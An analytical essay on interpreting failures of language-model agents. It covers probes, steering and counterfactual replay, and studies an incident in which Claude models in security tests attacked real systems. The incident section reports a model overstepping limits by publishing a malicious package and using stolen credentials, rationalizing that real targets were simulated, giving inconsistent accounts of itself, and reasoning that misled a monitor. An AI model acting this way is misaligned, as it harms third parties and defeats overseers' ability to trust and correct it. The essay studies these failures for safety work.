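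The reply doesn't work if the circuits represent different algorithms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports some pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the model used different mechanisms. The evidence is weaker when one of the circuits works on both variants, because that circuit might contain both mechanisms.

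A description can also become so general that it no longer answers the question. "The model copied the tool's name from earlier in the text" is true whether `get_weather` came from the tool list or from the previous call, but only the second explanation implies that clearing the conversation would have changed the outcome. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to predict behaviour and let people control it. By that standard, an investigator needs further tests to choose between circuits only if they predict different results for a change the operator might make.

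## Following a decision across many steps

A circuit explains one choice on one fixed prompt. By the time a support agent issues an unwanted refund at step twelve, it has reasoned, called tools and read the results eleven times, and may have changed some records. The cause may be a mistake at step three, which by then is ordinary text in the prompt.

### How an early mistake reaches a later step

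One way a decision can affect later steps is through the transcript, because whatever the agent writes becomes part of its later input. Models also seem to question their own text less than text from other sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment called *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which researchers took wrong claims from models' reasoning about maths and logic and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

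An earlier decision can also affect later steps through the environment. An agent that damages a file will encounter the damaged file later, even if its prompt no longer mentions the edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite *ChainSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the project to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

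*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a May 2026 position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, divides agent failures into two kinds. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something wrong at one point, as when a web agent picks the right link but leaves out a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. The paper's example is an agent that has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com but searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia.

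An agent can make a wrong decision and then run many steps properly before anything looks wrong, so an investigator may examine the wrong step. Reading the transcript doesn't reliably prevent this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step as the decisive one. The rule matched existing labels in 67 to 96% of cases, but it did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the high agreement reflects how people wrote the labels rather than how agents fail.

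### A web agent that invents page elements

In November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues published a fuller study of the web agent that chose actions missing from its list. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites for up to ten actions per task. Each prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of the available actions and at most the last three steps. The model wrote one sentence of thought and then an action. Of 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were invalid because they were not on the list.

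In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax website. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been valid. The researchers read the last few layers with the logit lens and found that invalid actions often converged on generic words such as "Search" (which often appeared first in Chinese), "Find" and "Explore", while valid ones converged on words from the page. This fits their interpretation that the model defaults to a typical way of using a website, regardless of whether the page allows it.

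They then trained probes to predict whether an action would be invalid. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80. They also steered the model along the probes' directions. Steering worked best at layer 17, when the model was starting to write the selector, the text that identifies a page element. The table shows how many invalid actions became valid and how many valid ones became invalid, both with the original JSON action list and with the same list rewritten as numbered lines.

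| Steering strength | Original list: fixed | Original list: broken | Numbered list: fixed | Numbered list: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | – | – |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

The 85% figure is the best of thirty combinations of position, layer and strength, so it is probably a little optimistic. An action counted as "fixed" if the new action was on the list, so even clicking a random link would count. Judging from the percentages, the test used about 41 invalid actions with the original list and 31 with the numbered one. With samples that small, the true drop caused by reformatting could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points.

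Tests on individual components were less successful. Aghzal and colleagues amplified each MLP layer tenfold on valid actions, and separately added random noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. The invalid actions that did result from amplifying a layer looked nothing like the agent's usual mistakes. In one, the name of a page element became "VAR-1" followed by a long row of zeros. Adjusting several components together worked slightly better, but the best of more than 40 settings fixed only 8.9% of invalid actions.

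The team also tested which part of the prompt was responsible, using cases where the invented element began with "Search". Adding noise to the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description or the start of the selector left it at 0.67 or higher. The list therefore matters, but the test doesn't show what about the list led the agent to invent a search box. Restoring the original state at layer 27, the model's last layer, recovered 0.36 of the lost probability, but restoring a state that late mostly puts back an answer the model had already computed. Restoring the output of any single attention or MLP layer recovered less than 0.08.

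An existing SAE with 131,072 features was no more helpful. The ten features that differed most between valid and invalid actions mostly promoted words with no apparent connection to the mistake.

Finally, Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs of valid and invalid actions for patching. For first steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, they deleted that action from the list and ran the agent again. It chose an invalid action in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged quickly. At the next step, the agent chose the same element in both runs 28% of the time, and the pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

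### A bad decision or a difficult page?

Aghzal and colleagues interpret the 0.80 AUROC as a sign that the model has committed to an invalid action before it starts writing. The probe might instead detect pages where this model often goes wrong, such as those without a search box.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It failed one task once and the other nine times. Suppose a predictor never looks at the current attempt and simply gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which makes 100 pairs:

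- In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are from the same task, so they tie and count as half.
- In 1 pair, the order is wrong.

AUROC = (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

Yet the predictor cannot tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task, where its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

On a large set of coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, methods that did watch the run, including probes on the model's internal states, mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early on, though some improved later. These methods predicted whether a whole run would fail, which is harder than predicting whether the next action will be invalid, so the web-agent probe may have detected more. A fair test would sample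 many actions from the same prompt and check whether the probe can separate the valid ones from the invalid. A probe at the last prompt token would fail this test, because the activations there are the same for every sample and any variation in the outcome must come from tokens the model writes afterwards. Such a probe can estimate the risk of an invalid action on that prompt, but it cannot detect a commitment the model has not yet made.

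The probes scored higher at the start of the selector, even in the first layer. Activations at that depth mostly reflect nearby text, so the probes might be detecting that the agent had begun to type into a box. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only the text would help settle this, but Aghzal and colleagues report no such comparison. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a text-only classifier could predict, after an agent's first tool interaction, whether the agent would later fail, using features such as word overlap between the question and the result.

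### Which assumptions fail?

Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents violate several assumptions behind standard methods. The first is localizability, which means that the behaviour has a small source within one step. The low success rate of their component interventions supports their view, but the tests were crude because they scaled whole outputs up or down at one late point, the start of the element's name, and mostly in late layers. Tenfold amplification can also push a model far outside its normal range, which may be why the model produced nonsense. A search for circuits on matched prompts might have found more.

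The problem is still unlikely to be limited to this agent, since Gong and colleagues found no small circuit behind their tool-call vector either. If the web agent's steering direction also combines contributions from many components, that would explain why steering worked so much better than adjusting components. More encouragingly, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports tracing tool use that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning to one feature. A crosscoder is a version of an SAE that represents two models with a shared dictionary, here to find what training changed. Researchers therefore have to test how localised a behaviour is in each case.

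Stationarity is the assumption that the inputs stay comparable. After every action, an agent sees a new page and a new history, so activations from step two of one run may have no counterpart in another. The deletion test shows this problem, but its first step still allows a good paired comparison because the two prompts differ only in one deleted action. An agent that loses its first choice and picks another valid one is behaving sensibly, so the 62% of cases without an error are not a failure of the method. Researchers could keep the 38% that produce an error, much as Gong and colleagues filtered their verb pairs, with the same limit on what they could conclude.

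The later divergence is also hard to interpret. Two runs that take different first actions should reach different pages, and the overlap between pages rose again to 0.63 and 0.67 over the next two steps. Aghzal and colleagues report no reruns with the list unchanged, so some of the divergence may have come from changes in the live websites. Because their prompts kept only three past steps, the study provides little evidence about agents whose context grows to thousands of tokens of history.

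The third assumption, temporal locality, is that the model represents a decision at the moment it acts on it. The study's evidence on this is weaker than it sounds, because the last prompt token precedes the action but belongs to the same step. A signal there doesn't show that the decision began in an earlier step. Steering at that token corrected at most 41.5% of invalid actions and made 10.8% of valid ones invalid, so much of the outcome seems to be undecided until the model begins its selector. An investigator can also handle an early decision by probing or patching an earlier token, as Lindsey and colleagues did for planned rhymes.

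*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes on a coding agent's activations can predict properties of its program up to 25 steps ahead. This could reflect a plan, but the difficulty of the task might also affect both the agent's current state and the later program. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same collection of runs, with ten attempts per task, and found that probes early in a run were poor at separating successful attempts from failed ones.

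When a signal does appear, its timing varies. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe for eventual failure had an AUROC of 0.86 in the first round of a crafting game with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. On a shopping task with a smaller Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.59 in the first round and 0.90 by the third. A probe might also correctly detect a plan that the agent later drops. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues found that research agents often abandon their current line of search, which breaks the link between early signs of uncertainty and the final result.

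The position paper adds a closed-system assumption, which the November study leaves out. Interpretability methods examine the model, but the same internal computation can lead to different results if a website has changed or a server is down. Suppose a payment system processes a refund but times out before confirming it, and the agent tries again. The customer receives two refunds, and no probe or circuit would explain that outcome, because its cause is in the payment system. The usual methods still apply to the question of why the agent made the second call, because the timeout message is part of the prompt.

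Researchers can also vary outside events directly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents worked in simulated environments on a local computer, and the software inserted one tool fault at a chosen point. Across 1,920 trials, whether the agents noticed the fault depended on whether the tool returned an explicit error. This experiment included the environment, so the assumption limits what researchers can learn from the model alone but doesn't prevent a causal study of the whole system.

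Other results depend more on the setup. Aghzal and colleagues tried only one SAE, trained on ordinary text, at the last layer, ten layers after the one where steering worked best, so their result doesn't show that SAEs cannot find features for this failure. Sensitivity to formatting is a known weakness of probes, but a probe trained on both list formats might avoid it. Even the original direction fixed 58% of errors on the numbered list, and that rate was still rising at the highest steering strength they report for it. The study also covers only one small model, as its researchers acknowledge.

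### Treating each step as a separate prompt

There is a good argument that long trajectories need no new methods. A language model carries from one step to the next only what its software puts back into the prompt. If an investigator fixes the transcript up to step twelve, the model's activations at that step depend only on the transcript and the weights. Explaining the refund at step twelve is then an ordinary single-prompt problem, and the investigator can compare the prompt with an edited copy rather than with a different step.

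*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this approach to improve how agents manage their context. Its system keeps everything before a decision fixed, changes what the model sees at that point, and samples the next action many times from both versions. It avoids rerunning the whole task because, according to the paper, later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

Aghzal and colleagues' own case study mostly works this way, because each probe and intervention acts on one step. The invented page elements are also an odd example of a trajectory-level failure, because software can detect the error in a single action by checking the list, and the study doesn't show that the error began several steps earlier. The researchers accept in the position paper that some failures fall between their two categories. The case study best tests how well the methods work on long, untidy prompts.

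Fixing the transcript does leave something out. Suppose the support agent misreads a policy at step three in 20% of runs and writes "refund approved" in its notes. At step twelve it issues a refund in 90% of runs with the note and 10% of runs without it:

overall refund rate = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Deleting the note from the step-twelve prompt would show that the note raises the chance of a refund from 10% to 90%. Patching might locate the attention heads that attend to it. Both results would be correct, but neither would explain why the agent wrote the note. To explain that, the investigator has to study the prompt at step three and measure a different token. If the misreading came from an unclear policy page that the agent found at step two, part of the explanation lies outside the model.

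A series of single-step explanations can cover such a chain if the investigator knows which steps belong to it and the steps connect. An intervention at step three affects step twelve only if it changes something the agent writes or does, and a small change in activations may leave every word the same. But one different word can lead to a different tool call and then to a very different run. Small effects at individual steps therefore can't simply be added together to get the effect over many steps.

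An agent's software may also remove old text from the prompt. The web agent saw only its last three steps, so a mistake at step one could affect step nine only through the state of the website or text that the agent had carried forward. An investigator who held the prompt at step nine constant could explain the action at that step without seeing the original mistake.

### Running the same situation again

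To measure how an early step affected a later result, researchers can return the agent to that step, change one thing and let it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs this kind of evidence, or evidence from a method validated against it. The changes they suggest include correcting an earlier error, replacing the history with harmless text of the same length, and attributing the same words to a different source.

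The environment has to be restored along with the transcript, and that is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. When they restored the saved states and continued, the results differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states with a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 with a rate of 20%. The saved files were exact copies but did not record how far the software had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position as well removed every difference.

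Neither comparing the restored copies with each other nor comparing final scores would have revealed the fault. The five copies of each state always matched, and the program retried failed calls and reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a language model does, but an agent that reads an unexpected error message could plausibly act differently.

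*ReplayRCA* (2026) checks its starting point by repeating every recorded action and confirming that every result matches exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the agent finish. Because a second attempt might succeed by luck, the method also replays the original action and lets the agent continue from there:

effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

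Suppose the support agent avoids the unwanted refund in 8 of 10 runs after a corrected step three, and in 5 of 10 runs after the original step. The correction then accounts for an improvement of only 30 percentage points, because half the runs avoid the refund without it. A single pair of runs could easily have shown a complete reversal or no effect. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives the same warning about an example in which a coding agent succeeded after reading a test file but failed after reading the documentation instead.

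Researchers can change a tool's result in the same way. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of search results and replays the run from that point. It attributes every later difference in the agent's behaviour to the missing document. That is right only if the rest of the process is deterministic. Otherwise, some of the differences would also appear in reruns with the document left in.

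The investigator must also decide whether to change only what the agent reads or the environment as well. Suppose the support agent wrote "refund approved" at step three and also marked the order as returned in the company's database. Deleting only the note measures the effect of the note. The agent may still look up the order at step eight, see that it was returned, and issue the refund. To measure the effect of the whole mistake, the investigator has to restart before step three or correct both the note and the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that a corrected history combined with a damaged environment may never occur in a real run.

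These experiments are harder on live systems. An investigator cannot return a public website to an earlier state, and a company cannot reverse real payments to repeat an experiment. The investigator can replace the tools with a program that plays back their recorded results, which works as long as the agent repeats its original calls. If a change leads the agent to make a new call, there is no recorded result, so the investigator has to simulate one, and the rest of the run depends partly on that guess.

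## Investigating a long incident with several methods

After an incident on live systems, investigators still have the transcript and the model, so they can question the model, restart it from chosen points in the transcript and read its activations. In 2026, Anthropic used all three methods to explain why Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

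The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts included a fictional scenario and a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

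The most serious case was a run of about 1,880 actions by Claude Mythos 5. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and it succeeded around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages. The model used login details from one of the machines to enter a company's database.

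In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After announcing a deeper analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it withdrew that conclusion. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the model favoured whatever interpretation of the evidence let it continue, and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

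Because Anthropic is investigating its own product, it has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight-week investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate work for METR, based solely on the company's August risk report.

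### Reading the reasoning and questioning the model

Anthropic relied mainly on reading what the models wrote before each action. Models don't write down everything that affects them, which is the usual weakness of this method. In this case, the written reasoning was also persuasive. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when it could see the reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning could mislead a human reader in the same way.

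Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence in front of it by showing each tool result from the run, without the surrounding text, to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled only 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. The 1% represents three cases, which would be less than 0.2% of all the actions, so these percentages must describe a smaller set of results.

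The gap is large, but not all of it has to be bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they lacked the earlier statement that there was no internet access. Suppose that statement justifies a 95% probability that the environment is simulated, and that a given tool result is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such result:

P(real) = (0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) = 0.17

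Calling the system simulated would still be reasonable. But after three independent results of the same strength, the probability that the system is real rises to 0.77, and Mythos 5 got far more than three. It could avoid concluding that the system was real only by assuming a simulation so good that no result would be evidence against it, and it never tested that assumption systematically.

Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a user message asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, even though evidence that the internet was real had grown.

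The share jumped back to about 40% just after a compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a long transcript with a summary. This suggests that something in the accumulated text had been keeping the share down. But the share fell after an earlier compaction, so shortening the transcript did not always have the same effect.

The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Describing the question as a private note that no operator would read raised the share of answers admitting harm from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Anthropic correctly argues that two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports of a belief, but the model may also have had no settled belief to report and composed each answer to fit the latest question.

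Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer example of this problem. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The second question may have prompted the model to check something it had overlooked, or simply signalled which answer the questioner expected. In either case, the second answer is poor evidence of what the model had represented when it attacked.

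### Editing the transcript and sampling again

Investigators can avoid relying on the model's account of itself by restarting the model from an edited transcript, as in the replay experiments described earlier. Anthropic calls this resampling. To follow the model for several steps, Anthropic had another Claude model make up the tool results.

The invented results and inserted text may be unlike anything in a real run. Resampling also keeps the earlier part of the transcript, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing misbehaviour already there. Because Anthropic used language models to grade the outcomes, it trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

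At two points early in the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic added details suggesting either a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, or a simulated one. It then let the model continue for five turns. The results for action 67, just before the model committed to the package, were approximately as follows:

| Evidence added | Reasoning says the target may be real | Model acts outside the test environment |
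|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

If the model had acted only because it thought nothing was real, the second row should show a much lower rate of action. The lack of such a drop is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's July account, but it doesn't show how much the model's estimate of the chance of a real target changed. If that estimate rose from 2% to 20%, the model might start to mention the possibility in its reasoning but still not consider it likely enough to stop.

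Another edit supports the idea of a high threshold. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The question of whether the system was real did affect the model's behaviour, but only a flat statement was enough to stop it from trying the original route. Neither "it believed it was in a simulation" nor "it didn't care" describes this well.

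The 45% is one rate to treat with caution. In a separate experiment at the same action, Anthropic sampled a single turn, and Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan about 77% of the time. The two experiments evidently counted different things. At either rate, the original decision could easily have gone the other way.

Resampling showed that Opus 4.7's action depended much more on apparent permission than on whether the company existed, which the transcript alone had not made clear. The model said in its reasoning that the company was real, so Anthropic tested whether it was relying on a belief that it had permission. When resampled from the unedited transcript, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record for a years-old business left the rate at 67%. Adding a banner to the system that prohibited access cut the rate to 23%, and in almost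 all of those cases the model only read from the system, without changing or breaking into anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. Near several harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message restricting the model to systems named in its task. The model never stopped without the message. It stopped 90% of the time when the message came last in the context, 55% when one turn of activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

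The fall from 90% to 40% probably exaggerates how quickly such a reminder would lose its effect in practice. If Anthropic kept the original turns after the inserted message, the model was reading a transcript in which it had apparently seen the restriction and ignored it three times. In most real runs, the model would have stopped at the first of those turns. A fairer test would let the model write the intervening turns itself. The original test still shows that a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an explicit instruction.

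Anthropic built new simulated exercises and ran models on them from the beginning, so that no run inherited a bad transcript. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model said in its reasoning that something about the situation was fake. It was right about the exercises, so the results are hard to apply to an incident where it was wrong.

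Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have taught the model to assume it is in one when in doubt. Anthropic also took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and gave it more tasks that reward behaviour such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). This is a causal result about the model's general tendency, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network at action 67.

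### Turning activations into text

None of these tests can detect a doubt that the model represented but never wrote down. To look for such doubts, Anthropic used two tools that read activations. One is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error between the original and reconstructed activations, as with an SAE, but an NLA encodes the information in text instead of a dictionary of features.

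The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or readable. The verbalizer at first produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This makes the output readable, but the verbalizer starts by imitating plausible guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

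NLAs also confabulate, or make false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, and a claim that the model is "rationalizing" cannot be checked against that text.

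There is indirect evidence that NLAs can pick up unspoken beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. Mentions of testing in the NLA descriptions became rarer or did not change in all eleven. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested made such mentions more common in all six evaluations where they tried it. They recommend using these rates only for comparisons, because the rates do not measure how strongly a model believes something.

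The subject of a text can also produce a misleading signal. In two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the NLA appeared to detect awareness of being tested, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Long incidents also take a lot of computation to analyse. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. One of the other models in Anthropic's investigation used roughly 50,000 tokens just on deciding whether its internet connection was real. Describing all of them would take about 25 million tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

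### Scoring words the model did not write

The template lens, or T-lens, gives an activation a score for each word in a chosen list. In the version described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the list has about 12,700 common words. For each one, Claude writes short passages that would naturally continue with that word, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages. Leaving out a small stabilising term, they then calculate a direction:

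direction = (covariance of activations)⁻¹ × (average before this word − average over all words)

The covariance measures how much the entries of an activation normally vary, separately and together. Suppose the average activation before "perhaps" is higher than the overall average by 2 in one entry and by 1 in another. If the two entries vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.5, the direction is (2/4, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2). The smaller difference gets more weight because that entry normally varies less. An activation's score for "perhaps" is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction.

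Anthropic says the averages in its incident assessment come from a text corpus, so it may have used a variant of this method. Either way, a score reflects how closely an activation resembles those that come before a word. It doesn't show what the word would refer to.

The lens misses a good deal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested it on words the model was about to write, and the right word was among the ten highest-scoring words only 67% of the time. Some words also scored highly on many transcripts for no apparent reason. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested the template lens on five open models, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". On average, the lens ranked the idea in its top ten for 21.7% of prompts. They were comparing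 it with their own method, but a rate that low makes the absence of a word weak evidence that the model lacked the concept.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions in these sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the model wrote no such words. The difference might reflect unspoken doubt or just phrasing. "This is probably a simulated service" is a natural sentence, and the T-lens detects states that resemble those just before the model writes "probably". Whether the control rules out the phrasing explanation depends on how closely its sentences matched in grammar as well as subject.

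The NLA results are consistent with this. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA description contained a "this is real" signal. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text contained neither the word "real" nor doubts about the simulation, since the NLA could otherwise have been paraphrasing the text.

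That control accounts for the written words but not for how realistic the evidence looked. Most of the tool results looked real even to fresh copies of Mythos 5, so the activations could well contain something like "this looks like a real payment page" even if Mythos 5 had not concluded that the page was real. Running the same NLA on a convincing simulation would help test this. If "real" appeared there just as often, the 19% would be little evidence that Mythos 5 knew the truth. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

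Anthropic then looked at 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the answer only if at least ten tokens showed a rationalization signal in three or more runs. 103 answers (4%) met this threshold. Some of the NLA's text described the model as building a justification for continuing.

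Anthropic itself offers a benign reading. In these answers, the model is arguing that the environment is simulated, and it would probably carry on with the task afterwards. "Building a justification for continuing" may therefore describe the text accurately without being evidence of a hidden motive. The NLA-based test had gone wrong in much the same way on the coding sessions about evaluations.

In one further control, Anthropic asked a different model, its internal research model, whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not but then continued the task. Ten of these answers had a stable rationalization signal, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped had none.

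However, an answer that stops contains no argument for continuing, so the NLA has none to describe, and the benign reading predicts the same result. A more informative control would have the model write the same argument in an exercise that really is simulated, where it has nothing to rationalize. The signal is also rare. At 10 in 210, a set of 15 answers would contain no examples about half the time by chance, and Anthropic does not say how many answers its control included.

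Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own but says it weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. That assessment seems fair for the "this is real" signal and slightly generous for the rationalization signal. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or internal tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Yet its July mistake came from the written reasoning, and the experiments that did most to correct it changed what the model saw and measured what it did. Anthropic did not test whether either internal tool would have predicted the model's next action better than the transcript alone.

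### Explaining a decision that rarely happens

Another incident involved the internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model's assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. The model looked for the target elsewhere, concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated system nearby. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

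The transcript suggests that the model stopped because it realised it was harming someone real. Anthropic restarted the model from that point, sometimes after an edit, and let it continue for up to ten actions.

| Change before restarting | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Identifying details altered to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
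| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The company's name clearly mattered, since the model never stopped once the details looked fake. But even with the real name, it kept going in 94.5% of continuations. The name explains why the model could stop at that point, and a complete account of the original run would also have to explain why it stopped there when it usually continued.

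Whether the model stopped depended partly on the words it happened to write. When its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped. The neutral sentence also raised the rate, so adding any text has some effect, but far too little to explain the 100% rate. If the model stops only after writing such a statement itself, it must write one in about 5.5% of continuations. In that case, the name would have given the model a small chance of recognizing that the situation was real, and when it happened to write that down, it would almost always have stopped.

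An internal analysis could try to explain the size of that small chance, or why the statement is so effective once the model has written it. Explaining why the model wrote it on this occasion would require a record of the software's random numbers, as with the sampled tool call discussed earlier.

A low rate at one point does not mean that stopping was unlikely over the whole run. Suppose every stretch of ten actions offers a fresh 5.5% chance, independent of the others. The probability of stopping at least once is then:

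over 100 actions: 1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 43%

over 500 actions: 1 − 0.945⁵⁰ = 94%

On this assumption, the model would probably have stopped eventually, and only the timing depended on luck. If the chances are strongly linked, so that once a model dismisses the name it keeps dismissing it, most copies might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Letting the continuations run for hundreds of actions would help settle the question, although the simulated tool results would become less and less like the real ones.

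The same caution applies to harmful actions. If an investigator restarts a model just before an unwanted refund and the refund happens in 5% of continuations, this does not show that it was a fluke, because an agent that faces a similar choice every day will make the mistake about once every three weeks.

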